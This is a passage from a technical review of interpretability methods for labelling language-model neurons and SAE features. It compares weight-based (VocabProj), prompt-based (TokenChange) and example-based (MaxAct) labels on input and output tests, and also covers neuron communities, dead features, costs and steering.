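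In early layers, much of a neuron's effect is at later tokens. *ADAG* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction. In those cases, its contribution had to pass through attention, which a vocabulary projection of its output weights leaves out. A neuron's input, by contrast, becomes less local with depth. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers.

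The best response is to limit vocabulary projection to late layers, where little later computation can change a neuron's effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tests the projection on neurons near the end of GPT-2 that help the model predict a later year than the one in the prompt. The researchers changed each neuron's contribution only along its direct path to the output. The measured effects differed from the projections in size but not in pattern. This supports the projection as a measure of direct effects, but the researchers deliberately excluded indirect ones.

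Researchers can also trace indirect effects one type of path at a time. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers are nearly constant, so the paper adds up what each neuron contributes through later attention layers. This describes the neuron more usefully, but it requires running the model on images, because attention depends on the input.

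### One neuron in two text collections

The weights determine what would activate a neuron, but not how often it happens. Consider a simplified version of the neuron that OpenAI's method labelled "days of the week". It fires on days and on the names of websites, but only after *on*, and on nothing else. Suppose researchers record 1,000 activations in school newsletters and another 1,000 in technology news:

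| | School newsletters | Technology news |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on days | 970 | 100 |
| Activations on websites | 30 | 900 |
| Covered by "days of the week after *on*" | 97% | 10% |
| Covered by "websites after *on*" | 3% | 90% |

The weights are the same in both columns, but the more accurate short label differs. Both labels describe something the neuron really does, unlike many of the patterns in the BERT study. Someone with only the weights couldn't tell which label to choose, because the choice depends on what the model will read.

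One could reply that both labels are incomplete, and that a label should describe the neuron's function over all possible inputs. "Days or websites after *on*" covers every activation in both collections, and would stay correct in a third collection. Someone looking for a hidden trigger would also want this kind of label, because it doesn't omit rare inputs.

A short label can cover a neuron that responds to only two things, but ROTATE finds about 50 channels in each weight vector, so a short label has to omit most of them. Suppose one concept adds 8 to a neuron's sum and occurs once in a million tokens, while another adds 3 and occurs once in a thousand. Over a million tokens, the first adds 8 in total and the second adds 3,000. A label for the neuron's strongest responses would include the first concept, while a label for its usual role would include the second. The weights show how much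 each concept adds to the sum, but not how often it occurs.

Giving all inputs equal importance is still a choice of text distribution. Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary allows about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 12 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A label that was accurate for most of these sequences could be wrong for nearly everything people write.

Inputs that usually occur together cause another difficulty. For example, a neuron's sum might rise by 3 in French text and fall by 4 if the text contains accented letters. "French without accents" correctly describes the function, but the neuron would rarely fire on ordinary French. An explainer that reads the two weights separately might label it "French".

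Neurons that never fire are the extreme case. Voita and colleagues point out that the silent neurons in OPT may be impossible to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. A label derived from the weights could name a trigger missing from the sampled text, as such labels sometimes did for dead SAE features in Gemma, or a direction that no text ever produces in the residual stream.

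In GPT-2, each neuron has a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. The bias indicates roughly how often the neuron fires, but not which of its possible triggers is most common. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that reappear in separately trained copies of the model usually have large negative biases and therefore fire rarely.

### Neurons that work in groups

A label for one neuron can also be correct and still say little about the model's behaviour, because several neurons may do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. They ran the model on 10 million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and scored each neuron at the last token:

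score = |activation × rate of change of log P(predicted token) with activation|

The score estimates how much the neuron affects the model's top prediction. As a check, the researchers compared the highest-scoring neurons with 28 neurons in layer 18 that another team had linked to addition. The top 40 included 17 of those 28 on plain addition, and more of them on sums involving months or weekdays.

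For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of up to 128. They set aside 17 neurons that ranked highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. KL divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model had been certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 would mean that this token's probability had fallen to about 82%, and 0.7 would mean about 50%. A group explained a set of layers on a prompt if it passed three tests:

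- Removing the group from those layers changed the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all neurons in those layers except the 17 always-active ones also changed it by at least 0.7.
- Removing the same neurons but keeping the group changed it by at most 0.2.

One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after *an*. On random prompts ending in *an*, removing these six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the roughly 86,000 other neurons in those layers, except four that are always active, caused a median divergence of only 0.053.

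Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect. The strongest, in layer 14, could produce most of the group's effect alone, but the other five compensated when it was removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Neurons can also divide a task instead of duplicating it. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found ten positional neurons that fire in similar but shifted ranges of positions. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. Describing one of them as "fires at certain positions" would leave out how it works with the others.

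These groups explain only a small part of Llama's behaviour so far. Some group explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, the real groups covered 10% of prompts, and groups with shuffled members still covered about 3%. Shilov and colleagues probably missed some groups, because they looked only at the last token of each prompt and allowed each neuron to belong to only one group per run of the clustering algorithm.

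Labelling individual neurons may still be worthwhile despite these results. A group of six is small enough to study one neuron at a time, and its members are the model's own units rather than features from a separately trained network. Shilov and colleagues also cite work by Tigges and coauthors, who found that short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model predicted their strong activations.

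But finding the groups took millions of prompts. Shilov and colleagues think the members of some groups write in similar directions. If so, comparing output weights across layers could suggest candidates without text, but they did not test this.

### Checking a label without text

The main tests of label accuracy, including OpenAI's simulation scores and the ROTATE paper's tests with generated sentences, run the subject model on text. A fully text-free method would need checks that don't run the model on text, and a few exist.

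Reconstruction measures whether the parts a method finds add up to the original weights. The sum of ROTATE's channels points in almost the same direction as the original vector, and Avrahamy and colleagues report that it is at least 0.7 times as long. This test can show that the channels leave out part of the neuron, but not that they are the right parts, because any vector can be split in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), but also of (1, 3) and (2, 1).

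ROTATE's channels were also stable across runs, which makes it less likely that they arose by chance from the random starting point. But a method can produce the same error on every run. Running it on random vectors as well would help detect such errors, as Lim and Lauw's comparison with random token lists did.

Some labels can be confirmed directly from the weights. For example, "raises the score of *until* relative to *the*" can be confirmed by comparing two entries in the vocabulary projection, as long as the label refers to the direct effect of a positive activation. A judge could also test whether a label's wording fits its neuron's token list by trying to match labels with the lists of several neurons.

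None of these checks can confirm that a label predicts the neuron's behaviour on real text. That behaviour depends on which vectors the earlier layers produce, how often they produce them, and what the later layers do with the neuron's output. Calculating the exact vectors for a given text requires running the earlier layers on it.

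## Weight-based, prompt-based and example-based labels compared

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the subject models, simulators and test texts differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the same units in all three ways and running the same two tests on every label. They used 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, and several thousand SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small.

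### Three labels for each unit

VocabProj, a weights-only method, uses vocabulary projection and takes 50 tokens from each end of the ranked list. For a neuron, it projects the output weights and ignores the gate and in vectors.

Their prompt-based method, TokenChange, measures what happens when the unit is much more active than usual:

1. Run the model on 32 random excerpts from the Pile, each 32 tokens long, and record the score of every possible next token at every position.
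2. Run it again with the unit's activation fixed at a high value.
3. Calculate the average change in each token's score across all positions.
4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

Although the excerpts are unrelated to the unit, the later layers still process its output, so TokenChange includes indirect effects that VocabProj misses. In the earlier example, a neuron directly raises the score of *mule* by 2 but lowers it by 1 overall wherever a later neuron responds. VocabProj would give *mule* a change of 2, while TokenChange would give 0.5 if the later neuron responded at half of the positions.

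Their example-based method, MaxAct, gives the explainer the five texts that activate the unit most strongly. For the Llama neurons, they also tested Choi and colleagues' published labels, which they call MaxAct++. Each of these labels had the highest simulation score among many candidates.

### The input test and the output test

The input test checks whether a label predicts what activates the unit. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The researchers run the subject model on all ten and record the unit's highest activation in each sentence. The label passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the unrelated five, however small the difference.

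This is a lenient test. An overly broad label can pass easily because the other five sentences are about something else. Gemini also has instructions to use words from the label, which helps labels that name specific tokens. But the test checks only for high activations, so a correct label for a gated neuron's negative activations could fail.

The output test checks whether a label predicts the unit's effect on what the model writes. The model continues three short openings, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the unit's activation at each of four values, which produces 12 texts. Two values are positive and two are negative, all large enough to change the model's next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. The researchers repeat this with two random units, and a judge model picks which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so guessing would be right a third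 of the time.

The first version of the paper names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and a later version names GPT-4o mini. To check the judge, three graduate students did the same task for 100 SAE features, and the model did better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues still describe the output test as fairly noisy.

### Results for neurons

The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons:

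| Label | Evidence | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VocabProj | weights | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | prompts | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| MaxAct | examples | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | examples, best of many candidates | 89.8 | 39.0 |

Example texts were clearly better for predicting activation, while VocabProj and TokenChange were better for predicting effects. VocabProj and TokenChange differed little from each other, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both tests.

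The scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable because an uninformative label passes them at different rates. The paper gives no chance level for the input test, but for a neuron it should be about 50%. A neuron in this model nearly always has some activation, so one of the two averages will be higher even if the label is wrong. An SAE feature, by contrast, is at exactly zero on most text. Here is what might happen with a wrong label:

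| Unit | Sentences written to fit the label | Unrelated sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.12, 0.05, 0.20, 0.08, 0.10 (average 0.11) | 0.09, 0.07, 0.11, 0.10, 0.08 (average 0.09) | passes |
| SAE feature | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | fails |

With another ten sentences, the neuron's label could just as easily have failed.

To correct roughly for chance, suppose that every label is either informative and always passes, or uninformative and passes at the chance rate. The share of informative labels is then

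(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

After this correction, the input-test scores are 42% for VocabProj, 48% for TokenChange, 71% for MaxAct and 80% for MaxAct++. The output-test scores, in the same order, are 19%, 16%, 5% and 9%. The advantage of example texts for predicting activation is therefore larger than it was in the raw scores. The correction also shows that even the best method on the output test gave an informative label for only about one neuron in five.

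VocabProj's 42% on the input test is probably not the most that weights can achieve, because its labels come from output weights. These labels can still predict activation when a neuron promotes words that often appear near its triggers, as "Ireland" does near "Dublin". Projecting the gate and in vectors might do better, but the researchers didn't try this on neurons. In their trial with 24 to 64 SAE features per model, projecting the encoder vector, which determines when a feature fires, generally gave worse labels than projecting the decoder vector. The differences are uncertain because the samples were small.

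### Results for sparse features

The same methods gave these scores for SAE features:

| SAE features | Input: MaxAct | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Output: MaxAct | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
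| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP output | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |

On the input test, all of these feature scores are lower than the neuron scores, but chance is close to zero for sparse features. VocabProj and TokenChange labels for GPT-2 Small's MLP features passed only about 6% of the time, which would be very unlikely if wrong labels often passed. A score of 50.1 is therefore good for Gemma's residual stream features, although the same score for neurons would mean that the labels were useless. Example-based labels score 30% for Llama's residual stream features and 86% for its neurons. Correcting for chance lowers the neuron score to about 71% and leaves the feature score at about 30%.

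MaxAct won the input test for all models and unit types. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that VocabProj and TokenChange both beat it on the output test just as consistently, but VocabProj lost to MaxAct on that test for both kinds of Llama SAE feature. It lost by more than 7 points on the residual stream features, and TokenChange only matched MaxAct there. The advantage of weights-only labels on the output test is therefore less consistent than their disadvantage on the input test.

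VocabProj also did worse on the output test in early layers, as expected, since many later layers can still change a unit's effect.

### Combining the evidence

A label can draw on more than one kind of evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once, and also joining the three finished labels together without rewriting them:

| Label | Neurons, input | Neurons, output | Gemma residual features, input | Gemma residual features, output |
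|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 89.8 (MaxAct++) | 45.8 (VocabProj) | 56.6 (MaxAct) | 56.5 (VocabProj) |
| One label from all the evidence | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Three labels joined | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

For Gemma's residual stream features, combining evidence raised both scores by about 10 points. For neurons, no combination beat the best single method on either test. The joined labels came close to MaxAct on the input test and VocabProj on the output test, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who wants one label to cover both. The researchers didn't join VocabProj labels to the better MaxAct++ labels.

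One label written from all the evidence did better in both columns for the input test, while the joined labels did better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect this has to do with the labels' length and format. A long, detailed description gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence containing a token that activates the unit, but a concise one may be easier to match with generated text. They also found that the labels depended on the explainer's instructions, especially for the combinations, which involve long inputs.

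A separate test gave broadly similar results. Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma SAE features, and labels based on all the evidence did best on both input and output. MaxAct did better than VocabProj on input and worse on output, although VocabProj's advantage was smaller than expected. The students judged input labels against the same examples that the MaxAct explainer used, which may have favoured MaxAct.

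### How often the labels agree

Two labels can both pass their tests and still describe different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 Gemma SAE features, considering labels that had passed both tests:

- **Similar (41%):** Both labels for one feature described genres of storytelling such as horror and drama.
- **Complementary (23%):** One feature's examples suggested political events and milestones, while its token list suggested days, weeks and months.
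- **More general (23%):** The token list suggested a broader concept than the examples did.
- **Unrelated (13%):** One feature's examples suggested notable places and organisations, while its token list suggested self-reflection and generalisation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found even less agreement in a study of 215 Gemma features. They built an agent called DAFI, which writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, runs tests, and revises the descriptions. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the features. The concepts were different but related for 63.7%, such as a feature that activates on *tourism* and promotes *Malibu*, *Kauai* and *Puglia*. They found no connection for the remaining 7%, including a feature that activates on *progress* and promotes British forms such as *whilst* and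 *enquiry*.

The exact percentages depend on when two concepts count as the same rather than related. When two researchers sorted 40 features into DAFI's three categories, they agreed on 70% of them. Both studies left out features whose labels had failed. Both still found that a correct label for one side of a feature, input or output, often doesn't describe the other. The two sides may well differ more in neurons, since a neuron's input and output weights can point in unrelated directions.

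### Labels for units that never fire

MaxAct can't label a unit that never fires in the text collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma SAEs were "dead" in this sense. The inputs they built using VocabProj and TokenChange activated 62% of the dead residual stream features but only 9% of the dead MLP features.

The token lists were far more useful here than the labels. Only 70 of the 576 features that fired did so on sentences that Gemini had written from the descriptions. One feature in layer 23 with a label about gaming fired on a sentence about "Player Agency" and branching narratives.

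The researchers don't report how many features fired on the same number of random tokens, so it is unclear how much the lists improved on guessing. The features may also just be rare. The collection behind Neuronpedia's Gemma labels has fewer than 5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what Choi and colleagues searched.

DAFI instead tests the feature on each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. It places each token after the opening marker, runs the model on this two-token input, and records whether the feature activates. For one feature in layer 18, the 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly contained *the*. Probing showed that the feature activates on Italian words such as *nel*, *nella* and *nei*, which combine *in* with *the*, and on related forms in other languages.

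Another layer 18 feature didn't fire on any of these inputs. When the agent put *Despite* before each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including *soundness* and *flawless*. So probing can find triggers that depend on context, but only if the agent tries the right context.

On 100 features, DAFI's input descriptions scored 88.5% when it started from token probing and 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples, up from 72.7% and 82.1% before revision. The score combines how often sentences that fit the description activate the feature with how often closely related sentences that don't fit leave it inactive, so overly broad labels score lower. The final scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the agent revises its descriptions to raise this score and keeps the best version.

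### What each method costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding examples for all of Gemma-2-2B's neurons in a small collection of 3.2 million tokens takes about 140 times as much computation as projecting all their output weights. Larger collections increase the difference. These estimates leave out the explainer, which both methods need to write the labels.

The paper also reports that TokenChange takes less computation than VocabProj, which can't be right for a whole model. TokenChange needs a separate amplified run over 1,024 tokens for each neuron, and Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons. That adds up to about 245 million tokens, 77 times the 3.2 million in the MaxAct scan. The computation the paper reports for TokenChange is enough for only about eight such runs. TokenChange takes less computation than the MaxAct scan only when labeling fewer than about 3,100 neurons.

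Token probing has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues calculate that it processes 87% fewer tokens than Neuronpedia's scan for one feature. For 100 features, it processed 86% more, because the agent ran separate follow-up searches for some features, whereas a single scan of a text collection covers every unit.

### Which label to use

| | Weights-only | Prompt-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
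| **Text the subject model reads** | None | 1,024 random tokens for TokenChange; every token in the vocabulary for probing | Millions to billions of tokens |
| **Cost of evidence** | One matrix multiplication per vector | Low for a few neurons, high for a whole model with TokenChange | High, but one scan covers all neurons |
| **Describes best** | Tokens that a late-layer neuron directly promotes or suppresses | Effects that include later layers; single tokens that activate a neuron | Texts that strongly activate a neuron |
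| **Fails on** | Triggers that depend on context; neurons whose role has no token list | Effects that occur only in particular contexts; triggers that need an untested context | Triggers missing from the collection; moderate activations; effects on output |

**For predicting activation**, example-based labels are the best choice if a suitable text collection is available, preferably with several candidate labels tested for each neuron. ROTATE splits a neuron's weights without using any text, and descriptions based on it won more comparisons on moderately strong activations. But the explainer that wrote them was given example texts as well as tokens from the weights, so the result doesn't show how well labels based on weights alone would do. Methods that avoid a text collection are less dependable. WeightLens found validated labels for only a quarter to three-fifths of transcoder features.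 Token probing looks more promising, although the results so far are for SAE features.

**For steering**, which changes a unit's activation to influence what the model writes, a label from the output weights or from TokenChange is a better starting point. Amplifying the feature for bidding and competition, for example, should make the model write about war. Either label is still only a hypothesis about the unit's effect. The DAFI study included a stricter output test that subtracts points for tokens a label wrongly includes. TokenChange labels scored 27.8% on this test, and DAFI's revised descriptions scored 66.7%. DAFI had an advantage because it used its scores to revise the descriptions.

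The list of high-scoring words can also be misleading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones, so their labels may not indicate whether amplifying a unit will make a concept more or less common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that frequent words often have long vectors, which can give them high scores regardless of what the feature means.

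Amplifying the unit once helps to check its top tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, take a feature's 20 top tokens from vocabulary projection, amplify the feature on the prompt "In my experience,", and measure how much the highest-ranked of those tokens gains. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has *primary* and its variants as its top tokens and fires on the same word, but amplifying it barely raises their probability. At high strength, the model repeats *school*, as if it were continuing from *primary*. A feature in layer 22 whose top token is *hair* passes the check, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair.

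On a steering benchmark with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features that passed this check raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 in both comparisons. The check may not help in every model. In Liu and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, choosing features with DAFI's descriptions did 30.5% better than the check and 23.2% better than no selection, which implies the check did slightly worse than no selection.

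The best way to label rarely firing neurons is to use their weights to suggest inputs and then run the model on them. The first inputs to try are the tokens listed for the gate and in vectors and those at both ends of the output list. Probing the whole vocabulary is also practical, because one pass over about 512,000 tokens can record every neuron's activations in Gemma-2-2B. If nothing activates the neuron, a label based on its output weights can still describe what it would promote, but not when it would fire.

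Separate labels for input and output avoid having to choose between these uses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats explaining a neuron's input and explaining its output as different problems that may need different methods and tests, and suggests that an ideal explanation would describe both.
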